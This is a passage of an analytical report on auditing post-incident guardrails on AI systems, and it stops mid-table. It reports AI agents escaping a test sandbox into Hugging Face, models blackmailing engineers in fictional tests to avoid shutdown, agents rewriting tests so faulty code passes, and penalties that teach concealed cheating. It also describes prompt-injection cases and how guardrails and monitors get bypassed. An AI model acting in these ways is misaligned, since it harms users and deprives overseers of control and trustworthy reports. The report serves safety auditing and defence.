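# Auditing and certifying safety guardrails added to AI systems after incidents

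## Guardrails added after an incident and what an audit of them covers

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that inspects an input, an output or a proposed action, and can block it, change it or pass it to a person. Companies that run AI systems install some guardrails before launch and add others after an incident, which is an event in which a deployed system caused harm or came close to causing it. A patch is any change the company makes in response, whether to a guardrail, the model's instructions, its permissions or the model itself. After several incidents, a system has many patches, each designed for one event, and eventually a customer or a regulator asks whether they work. To find out, an auditor examines evidence about the system against stated criteria.

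The operator's own list of incidents may be incomplete. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, points out that staff often do not recognise an AI incident when it happens, because it first appears as an ordinary security alert and only later analysis of its cause reveals the AI's role.

### The parts of a deployed system

The core of the system is a language model, a program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The operator begins every conversation with a system prompt, a standing text that sets out the model's job and limits. Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to look up an order or send an email. An agent is a model that chooses its own tool calls, reads the results and continues until the task is done. Guardrails act at various points in this process, and monitoring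 records what happened so that staff can investigate.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides agents slightly differently (into model, tools, environment, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails) and warns that a well-trained model can still fail through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, concludes that evaluators should assess the whole assembly, including its memory and recovery procedures. One benchmark Liu cites, WildClawBench, keeps the tasks and workspace constant and changes only the software around the model, and the results change with it. An auditor therefore learns rather little about a product from a safety score for its model alone.

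Guardrails differ in when they act. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents' actions can be traced, distinguishes between checks that decide whether a proposed tool call may proceed, monitors that track changes during the run, and verification that inspects the traces and side effects afterwards. Of these, only the check before the call can prevent a payment. Guardrails also differ in where they sit. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) observe in *guardscope* that a check can assess only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

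Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and issues refunds. One email about a damaged delivery contains a sentence stating that refunds for this order now go to a different bank account. The agent follows it and pays a stranger €480. The retailer responds with three patches: a €200 cap on each refund, enforced in code; a judge (a language model that decides whether something is allowed) that reads each refund call before it goes through; and a new line in the system prompt that forbids the agent from taking payment instructions from emails.

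The example resembles real cases. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that an agent processes. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one that outside researchers reported in 2025, in which an email disguised as a follow-up on restructuring plans got ChatGPT to hand over employee data in half of the test runs. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can grant refunds and whom some customers will try to mislead. A sensible employer gives that worker rules, expects that customers will sometimes succeed anyway, and has a separate system limit how much the worker can refund.

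### Five kinds of patch

The easiest patch is a new instruction in the prompt. It changes only the text the model reads, so an operator can ship it within minutes. It leaves a dated line in the prompt's history, if the operator keeps one, but no record of whether the instruction made any difference in a given conversation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) states that a prompt cannot guarantee the behaviour it requests. An auditor has to run the same cases with and without the instruction to learn whether it works.

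A guardrail written as a rule in code is a change to ordinary software. It produces the same result for the same input every time, and it leaves source code, tests and, if the programmer added logging, a log entry for every block. Its weakness is usually its location, because some commands may not pass through it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The database was on Railway, a hosting company. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, the company's dashboard already delayed every deletion by 48 hours, but the agent sent its command straight to a programming interface that deleted at once. The original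 rule had no fault, but it did not cover that interface. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the interface.

When a decision needs more judgement than a rule can capture, the operator can add a judge or a classifier, a model trained to sort content into categories. Either one records a verdict for each case, sometimes with reasons, so an auditor can count its errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge developed partly in response to incidents in an internal log, such as an agent deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction. The judge checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the judge into approving something dangerous.

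Tighter permissions and isolation limit what the system can do. The evidence for them is a configuration, which an auditor can check directly by attempting the forbidden action. The agent in the Railway case had found an access token that covered the customer's entire account, although Railway offered narrower ones. OpenAI's system card for an early version of Codex, its coding agent, lists mitigations for four risks. Cutting off the agent's network access is a mitigation for three of them: harmful tasks, honest mistakes and prompt injection. Isolation is attractive because it covers many risks without anyone having to foresee the particular failure. However, it makes the system less useful, because every new capability needs a new exception.

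A training patch changes the model's weights. In December 2025 OpenAI shipped a newly trained model for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after its own automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which the user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email makes it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. A training patch gives an auditor a new model version and test scores from before and after, but no line of code or instructions to read and no obvious way to tell what else changed.

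An operator may use two kinds of patch for one problem, as OpenAI did with a harmless fault: its models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a training reward that favoured metaphors with creatures in them. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap. It also published a command that removes the instruction, which lets an auditor compare the model's behaviour with and without the patch.

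### Counting a guardrail's errors

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of cases it should block that it lets through. Its false-block rate is the share of acceptable cases that it blocks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of guardrails against attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, notes that an attack succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training. A miss therefore does not always lead to harm.

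Anthropic's first published figures for the Claude Code judge give a worked case. The counts below follow from its percentages, rounded to whole actions.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 43 | 9 | 52 | Miss rate 17% |
| Acceptable actions | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 | False-block rate 0.4% |

Lowering one of these rates tends to raise the other. The judge works in two stages, a quick filter that favours blocking and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the acceptable ones. The review allowed most of the acceptable actions that the filter had blocked, but it also let more of the dangerous ones through.

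The sample of 52 cases is also small. With 9 misses, a standard 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. All 52 were actions that somebody had noticed, either at the time or on later review. The table cannot show what share of blocks is justified, because its two rows come from separate collections and that share depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one call in a thousand is dangerous, then among 100,000 calls the judge would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about five blocks in six would interrupt legitimate work. Staff who see mostly false alarms may be tempted to switch the guardrail off.

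A miss rate is meaningful only alongside the test set and version that produced it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later results for the same product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another study, the judge missed 11% of dangerous commands, while paid human testers who saw the same commands approved 86% of them. The 17%, 11% and 7% figures do not establish steady improvement, because the test cases differed each time, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the rate on real traffic.

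### Testing, audit and certification

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and recording what happens. The operator can do this, as Anthropic did when it counted 9 misses, or an outsider can, as Apollo did. An auditor also checks whether 7% meets a criterion set beforehand, whether customers use the same version that Apollo attacked, and whether the test cases resemble the incidents that led to the patch. The answers may be in change logs and incident reports as much as in test scores. A certificate is a named body's statement that a defined version of a system met defined criteria under defined conditions, and it can be no more precise than those definitions.

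In practice, most of the evidence comes from the operator. Anthropic concedes that companies use their own methods to test their systems' resistance to prompt injection, and that nobody independently verifies the results. Outside tests such as Apollo's have begun to address this, but the operator still commissioned the work and published the numbers.

### The inventory

Before testing anything, the auditor needs to know what is there. For the invented retailer, the first draft of the inventory might look like this:

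| Patch | Incident | Owner | Place in the request path | Version | Tests | Reason for remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund cap, €200 | Wrong-account refund | Payments team | Payment service, on every refund | 1.2 | Refunds of €199, €200 and €201 | Limits the loss from any bad refund |
| Refund judge | Wrong-account refund | Support software team | Between agent and payment service | Instructions 3; model version not recorded | The incident's email and 40 ordinary refunds | Compares the account with the order |
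| Prompt line on payment instructions | Wrong-account refund | None named | System prompt, before the agent reads the email | Prompt 18 | None | Not recorded |

The prompt line belongs in the inventory because the retailer relies on it. It is not strictly a guardrail, because it acts inside the model's context and cannot block anything.

Much of this is ordinary record-keeping. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) asks organisations to specify who owns safety regressions, how they version prompts and policies, and how they document incidents. Any gap in the table is already an audit finding. If the retailer's supplier replaces the model behind the judge, the 41 test cases no longer describe the judge in use, and nobody at the retailer would know. The table also shows that the cap does not check the account, so only the judge and an untested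 sentence can stop a €150 refund to a stranger. The auditor will also want to know whether the judge fails closed, meaning that it blocks the refund when it cannot reach a verdict.

Operators are most likely to leave the last column blank. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that the software around a model is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. A guardrail that is no longer needed still blocks legitimate work, and it can obscure what the other guardrails do. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) adopted a standing rule for this, the "Sunset Law", which prioritizes removing complexity over adding protection.

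Wu's study follows a personal-assistant agent that he runs himself. By June 2026 its stack, the set of guardrails acting on one system, came with 827 governance checks. Each check belonged to a rule that recorded its severity and the general lesson behind it, a better inventory than most operators could produce. Over eight weeks Wu documented 22 incidents in which every automated indicator stayed green for a time. He selected them for that property, so they cannot show how often the checks succeeded. But 67 of the 827 checks had passed for months while running an empty piece of code. Even if every entry in such an inventory has an owner, an incident and a good reason, the auditor still has to find out whether fixes that each answer one event amount to a system whose safety anyone can judge.

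## Reconstructing the incident and deciding what the fix must cover

Every patch is based on someone's account of what went wrong. If that account covers only the most visible cause, the patch probably will too, and it can pass all its tests while the same harm recurs through a different cause. An auditor therefore has to reconstruct the incident and decide which events the patch should prevent before testing whether it prevents them.

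### From the timeline to the causes

Wu, who runs the personal-assistant agent with 827 governance checks, follows a fixed procedure before he changes any code. He writes a timeline, to the minute where the logs allow it. He draws the causal chain from the first outside event to what the user saw, marking which way the program went at each branch. He asks why the failure happened then and not earlier. Usually, several conditions that were harmless separately, often for a long time, had coincided for the first time. He then sorts the causes into three layers. The trigger is the outside event that set off the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that let it spread, and the concealer is the gap that kept people from noticing.

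Suppose the invented retailer's records show the following. The customer-service agent has read emails since its launch in January. In March the payments team allowed refunds to new bank accounts because some customers had closed their old ones. In May the retailer stopped asking staff to approve refunds below €500. On 9 June at 10:02 the email with the planted sentence arrives, and at 10:04 the agent calls the payment service with the account number from the email. The service pays €480, and the dashboard shows the case as resolved. On 18 June the real customer writes to ask where the money is.

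Neither the March change nor the May change was reckless. Without the first, the money would have gone to the customer's old account, and without the second, a member of staff might have spotted the new one. The three layers, with the retailer's patches beside them, look like this:

| Layer | In the retailer's incident | Patch that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sentence in an email names a new bank account | Prompt line |
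| Amplifier | The payment service accepts any account the agent supplies, and no person approves the refund | Refund judge; the €200 cap limits the loss |
| Concealer | The dashboard counts every completed payment as a success | None |

The empty cell is the most useful part of the table because it shows that if a €150 refund gets past the judge, the retailer will again learn of it only when a customer complains. A daily list of refunds sent to an account other than the one that paid for the order would have exposed the June loss within a day. To address the amplifier, the payment service could refuse any new account that the customer has not confirmed after logging in, and pass those cases to staff.

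A reconstruction depends on its records, and missing records can be mistaken for a sign that nothing went wrong. The longest silent failure in Wu's collection was a backup that did not work for 60 days. He tested and rejected six explanations before he found that the operating system was denying access to the backup disk. The operating system had also been blocking his diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that he had logged as normal. If the retailer searches for other misdirected refunds and finds none, the auditor should check that the payment log stores account numbers at all.

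### Why a repair of the trigger invites recurrence

Wu looks beyond the trigger because the number of possible triggers is unlimited. The next planted instruction may be in a PDF or a chat message, where a prompt line about emails does not apply. Amplifiers and concealers are limited in number, and the operator controls them.

One of Wu's incidents began when a single malformed character in text his system had collected from the web caused a request to a language model to fail. A logging mistake then sent the error messages into the same channel as the data. A second model, which was meant to find themes in that data, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at an AI company, and the system delivered it to Wu as a routine digest. Cleaning up the character would have removed only one cause of such errors. The most important repair was a tiny change that sent error messages to a separate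 channel, so that no error, whatever its cause, could reach the second model by that path.

This is one of Wu's 22 incidents, which date from 9 April to 2 June 2026. Besides the governance checks, the system had 4,286 unit tests, each checking a small piece of code. The tests caught almost none of these failures, as expected given how Wu selected the incidents. He attributes about 70% of the discoveries to a person reading what the system had sent.

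Wu describes three stages in applying a lesson from an incident. A point fix repairs one bug in one place. A general rule states the lesson so that it applies elsewhere, but it works only if programmers remember it. An automatic scanner then searches all the code for violations, every day and after every change. In one case, he repaired a script that used a software module without importing it. Two days later, a tool that edited scripts in bulk introduced the same mistake into eight others. Each script hit an error at the new line, but a safeguard let it continue, so all eight skipped the validation the edit was supposed to add, and every test still passed.

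By the end of the study, Wu had 23 general rules and 14 scanners. Every failure that recurred had received only a point fix, and none recurred after its lesson was built into a scanner. This is encouraging, but the scanners were at most weeks old, and a scanner finds only patterns its author already knows. Silent failures kept appearing in new forms at a roughly constant rate. One came from a repair, a helper for retrying failed requests that silently stopped twenty scripts halfway through. Wu's retrospective audit of 15 incidents also found that his checks were much better at blocking repeats than at anticipating new failures.

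The retailer's prompt line is a point fix. A general rule might be that text from outside the company may never decide where money or goods go. A scanner could then search for tools that take a destination from the agent instead of from the customer's record. It might well flag the tools for changing a delivery address and sending gift cards, which nobody has attacked yet.

A study of one system is enough to show that a repaired bug can return at eight sites within two days, or that a system can fail for weeks while passing thousands of tests. It can also follow a repair over time, which a survey of many systems at one moment cannot. It cannot show how common these problems are, and Wu does not claim that his frequencies apply elsewhere. Wu and an AI model, Claude, helped build the system and also classified its failures, with no independent reviewer. This matters most for the finding that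 every recurrence followed a trigger-level repair, because it is easy to label a repair as superficial once it has failed.

### Two experiments on turning incidents into rules

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system meant to automate the step from incident to rule. The system checks after an agent's tool calls whether an incident has occurred. If one has, the agent contains the damage where it can, then writes a guardrail rule that blocks similar plans in later tasks. The researchers tested the system on three agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, one that acts in a simulated household, and one that uses a web browser. Each agent started with no guardrail rules and went through a set of risky tasks three times, with AIR adding or refining rules after any incident.

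| Agent | Tasks | Incidents with no rules | Second round | Third round | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 incidents, so the rules must have covered more than the events that prompted them. But all three rounds used the same tasks, so the fall in incidents measures protection against repeats. The rules might do less well on tasks that weren't used to write them. AIR mistook none of 50 safe household tasks for an incident, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. That rate covers only incident detection, and an operator would also want to know how often the new guardrail rules block safe plans.

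Choosing a rule's scope is hard. In the same study, Xiao and colleagues let GPT-5 write the rules that define an incident, and some were too narrow and others too broad. A rule against putting a metal fork in a microwave misses other dangerous objects, while a rule that a microwave may cause a fire raises false alarms. The researchers conclude that people need to check and correct such rules.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, condensed 461 records of coding agents misbehaving into 15 rules, then tested the rules on new tasks. The misbehavior included rewriting a test so that faulty code would pass. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the stage of the work it covers. An auditor would like this format because it puts the intended scope in writing. The rules are instructions to the model, like the retailer's prompt line,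 although Dai and Wang call them guardrails.

The researchers then gave Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 tasks that had not been used to write the rules. It attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that succeeded in every respect rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules, which it never did without them. Abnormal behaviour also persisted in 33 of the 74 tasks where it had occurred without the rules.

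Testing on new tasks gives better evidence than rerunning old incidents, although these tasks resembled the old ones. They came from the same collection, each included a step designed to provoke misbehaviour, and every run started from a copy of the same software project. The three reviewers could also see which runs had used the rules. Despite these advantages, more than a quarter of runs were still abnormal with 15 rules distilled from 461 failures. This result is only loosely comparable with AIR's near-zero counts, because the agents differ and AIR can block an action. Still, an auditor who sees a recurrence rate near zero should ask whether the test cases were the incidents themselves.

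### OpenAI's first repair in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills internally, with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline detailed enough to apply Wu's layers to the incident.

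In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a shared internal service to exchange messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged the same activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. The security team closed one known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. By 8 July agents had regained internet access by another route. Over the following days they entered Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI connected the two events only on 20 July.

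The first repair dealt with one route and some stolen credentials, but the isolated machines could still reach a shared service with internet access, which is plausibly the amplifier. The concealers also remained. OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on these evaluations, and the people leading the July response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The pressure on the agents was also likely to continue. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded some of the same probing behaviour.

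The later response is much broader. OpenAI is isolating its test machines more strictly, training models to stop when a task is impossible, and requiring monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which sufficiently capable models use tools. It has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI states that its current monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it also says that, while investigating, it improved its monitor's detection of the behaviour in this incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". In its post, OpenAI does not say how much of that improvement is in the deployed monitor, and it gives no result for the version that existed before the incident.

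The finding is therefore decent evidence that the monitor would raise an alarm if a very similar incident happened again. It is weak evidence about what the June version would have caught in July if OpenAI had switched it on, which OpenAI could test by running that version on the July records. It is weaker still as evidence about an unfamiliar incident, which OpenAI could test by running the current version on incidents that did not influence its development. OpenAI also uses a separate check in its products that reviews agents' actions. That check would have flagged many of the dangerous actions too, and OpenAI does not describe tuning it on the incident.

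Even a perfect monitor would have helped only if someone acted on its alerts, and on 27 June the staff who received an alert let the evaluation run. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing, mainly in Austin, Texas. Waymo issued a recall, in this case a software update, and explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

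Waymo's software had long included a feature that kept cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Together, these sometimes caused the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo's fix made cars prioritize staying stopped while the bus's lights flashed or its stop arm was out, and it included other, unspecified improvements around school buses. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

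Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, the last on 14 November. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's schools had counted 20 that school year, the twentieth on 1 December. The recall therefore did not account for at least eight of the 20. Those may have had other causes, or Waymo may not have finished its analysis.

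The violations reported after the fix need to be sorted by date. Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained of five violations after that letter. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved the old software, but the violation on 1 December cannot have. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo nevertheless said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

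NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update addressed a different fault, in which the car overrides its own decision to wait. Because the error this time came from the remote assistant, the car would probably have passed a regression test for the original fault.

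On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This does not show that the fix did nothing, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, whereas the regulator had up to a year afterwards to collect reports. The rate of incidents could still have fallen, and checking this would require the number of encounters with school buses before and after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator keeps the total confidential and that a query is not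 a finding of failure. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

An auditor could therefore reach two different conclusions about the same update, depending on the claim being checked. Waymo's cars may well no longer drive on because they think they are blocking a school bus. But they were still passing stopped school buses on 12 January, and parents in Austin would have cared mainly about that.

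## Why AI failures are harder to localise than software faults

Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to an interaction between one software release and an older feature. Programmers can usually locate a fault in conventional software this way. They find and edit the faulty lines, and the version history shows anyone exactly what changed.

Software engineers can also work out what else an edit might affect. A regression test selection tool keeps a dependency graph, which records which tests run which parts of the code. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) explains that the tool compares the edited code with the graph, runs only the tests that the edit could affect, and then updates the graph. With a finer graph, the tool selects fewer unnecessary tests, but the graph takes more work to build. In an example from *Managing Object-Oriented Integration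 and Regression Testing*, a coarse analysis required retesting all five classes (units of related code), while a finer one required retesting only the edited function and one other.

In safety-critical software, the selection of tests must also be safe, meaning it includes every test whose result the edit could change. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (Jones, 2016) describes a safe method that cut the number of test runs by 97% when tried on a working internet name server.

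Suppose the invented retailer lowers its refund cap from €200 to €150. The graph links the cap to the payment service and its refund tests. The tests for changing a delivery address never run that code, so the retailer can skip them and tell an auditor why.

### What changes with a language model

The retailer's agent uses the same weights to read a complaint, look up an order and write an apology. As far as anyone can tell by inspecting the weights, no group of them handles only refunds. Patching the model with more training changes weights that contribute to everything it does, so a dependency graph would link the patch to every test.

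The inputs are also harder to cover in testing. A payment form accepts an account number in a fixed format, but the agent accepts any text a customer can write. Because the model normally picks each word partly at random, the same email can produce different actions on different days. If the agent mishandles an email 1% of the time, it still has about a 37% chance of passing 100 consecutive tests on that email.

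Even finding out why one run failed can be difficult. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu et al., 2026) studied agents that edit spreadsheets with the help of a "skill", a set of written instructions. When an agent failed, a language model diagnosed the failure and proposed an edit to the instructions. The study compared a model that saw only the log of the run with one that could also open the files, check the correct answer and test a repair. On 33 failures, the two diagnoses agreed strongly in 4 cases and clearly disagreed in 18. Where the log contained a parsing error, the log-only model blamed that error in 57% of cases, compared with 14% for the model that could investigate. In one case, the log-only model invented three causes for a failure although the spreadsheet was already correct. An auditor should therefore ask whether the operator reproduced the incident and confirmed the cause, or only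 read the log.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that changing a model's weights for one task can affect its behaviour on others comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. It contained 6,000 programming requests, each deliberately paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw.

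The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also began to give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans or praising Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

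Secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content. An auditor who tested the model only on programming would have missed the worst results of this training.

Later work shows that the effect is less general than the headline figures suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers chose the eight questions because they gave interesting results, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 240 prompts. Two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned in both training runs,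 and three more did so in one of the two.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early might prevent the misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues, who had followed a smaller model through its training, doubted that this would work. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment, but this was largely an effect of how long the training answers were. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again switch between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

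Nobody has settled why the effect spreads. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations: training strengthens a "persona" already latent in the model, the model infers an intent from the data, or the training process favours broad changes. Research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) supports a version of the third explanation, in which general misbehaviour is an easier and more stable solution for training to reach than misbehaviour in one subject. The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give directly harmful recommendations.

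Inspecting a training patch's data is a weak substitute for testing the patched model. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, then removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A patch's effect also depends on the model it is applied to. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. An operator that applies last year's training patch to this year's model therefore cannot assume that last year's test results still hold.

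### Side effects of a change in wording

A patch can have side effects even if it doesn't change the model's weights. In one experiment, Ni and colleagues added proposed edits to a spreadsheet agent's instructions one at a time and recorded which tasks began to pass or fail. After one edit, 57 tasks began to pass and 21 began to fail. After another, 26 began to pass and 46 began to fail.

Most of the repairs were related to the edit's purpose, but most of the breakages were not. At each step, the researchers chose the candidate edit that ranked best on a sample of 32 tasks and discarded any that lowered the score there. The edit with a net loss of 20 tasks had passed this check.

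Some of these tasks would have had different results without any edit, because the agent's runs vary. With the original instructions, the pass rate of the larger of the two models tested had a standard deviation of 8.1 percentage points across three repetitions. To separate the effect of an edit from this noise, an auditor would also run the old instructions twice and count how many results change between those runs.

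The retailer's prompt line about payment instructions could do the same kind of harm. It might stop the agent from using planted bank details but also make it ignore a customer who writes to correct a misspelled name. Rerunning the email from the incident would not reveal that second effect.

### Training on the test

Anthropic met the problem of scope when it tried to repair some of its own models, which had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of the training had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in it. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat, so it had not taught the models how to behave as agents with tools. Because the main cause was something missing from the training data, it could not be traced to a faulty line, as a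 software fault often can.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

The patch succeeded on that test, but the training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such a patch risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had received this kind of training. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

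A much smaller dataset worked better. It contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which had no tools and faced no temptation itself, gave careful advice. Training on it matched the roughly 1% result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on the separate audit. The improvement is more convincing because the training did not resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training reasonable for a narrow fault, such as one trick for getting past a model's safety training. An operator has to work out which kind of fault it has before choosing a patch, and may not be able to tell from the incident alone.

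Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that a repair can also fail when prompts resemble the data that caused the fault. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers like code, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. At that rate, an auditor who samples 100 answers has about a two in three chance of seeing no misaligned ones.

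The difference was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad data from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 22.3% of the time with the code format. These repairs lower the rate in both settings, but a model can pass general safety questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles the original training data. If the retailer's supplier trains the model to ignore payment instructions in emails, the auditor should test it with emails about damaged deliveries as well as with general questions about fraud.

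### When a penalty favours concealment

A training patch often works by penalising bad behaviour that a monitor detects. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analyses mathematically when such a penalty stops an AI model from cheating and when it teaches the model to cheat less visibly. The analysis covers agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Cheating here means getting the reward without doing the task, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes.

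The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly, or report that the task is impossible. Success earns a reward of 1, and all costs are in the same unit. The example values are Hochberg's and are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of tasks that honest work cannot solve | 0.3 |
| w | Probability, in the agent's estimate, that a given task is unsolvable | 0 to 1 |
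| e | Cost of honest work on a solvable task | 0.05 |
| k | Cost of any attempt to cheat | 0.01 |
| c | Extra cost of concealing it | 0.02 |
| dₒ | Probability that the monitor detects open cheating | 0.9 |
| dₖ | Probability that the monitor detects concealed cheating | 0.1 |
| r | Reward for a correct report that a task is unsolvable | 1 |
| σ | Share of those reports that the developer checks | 0.2 |

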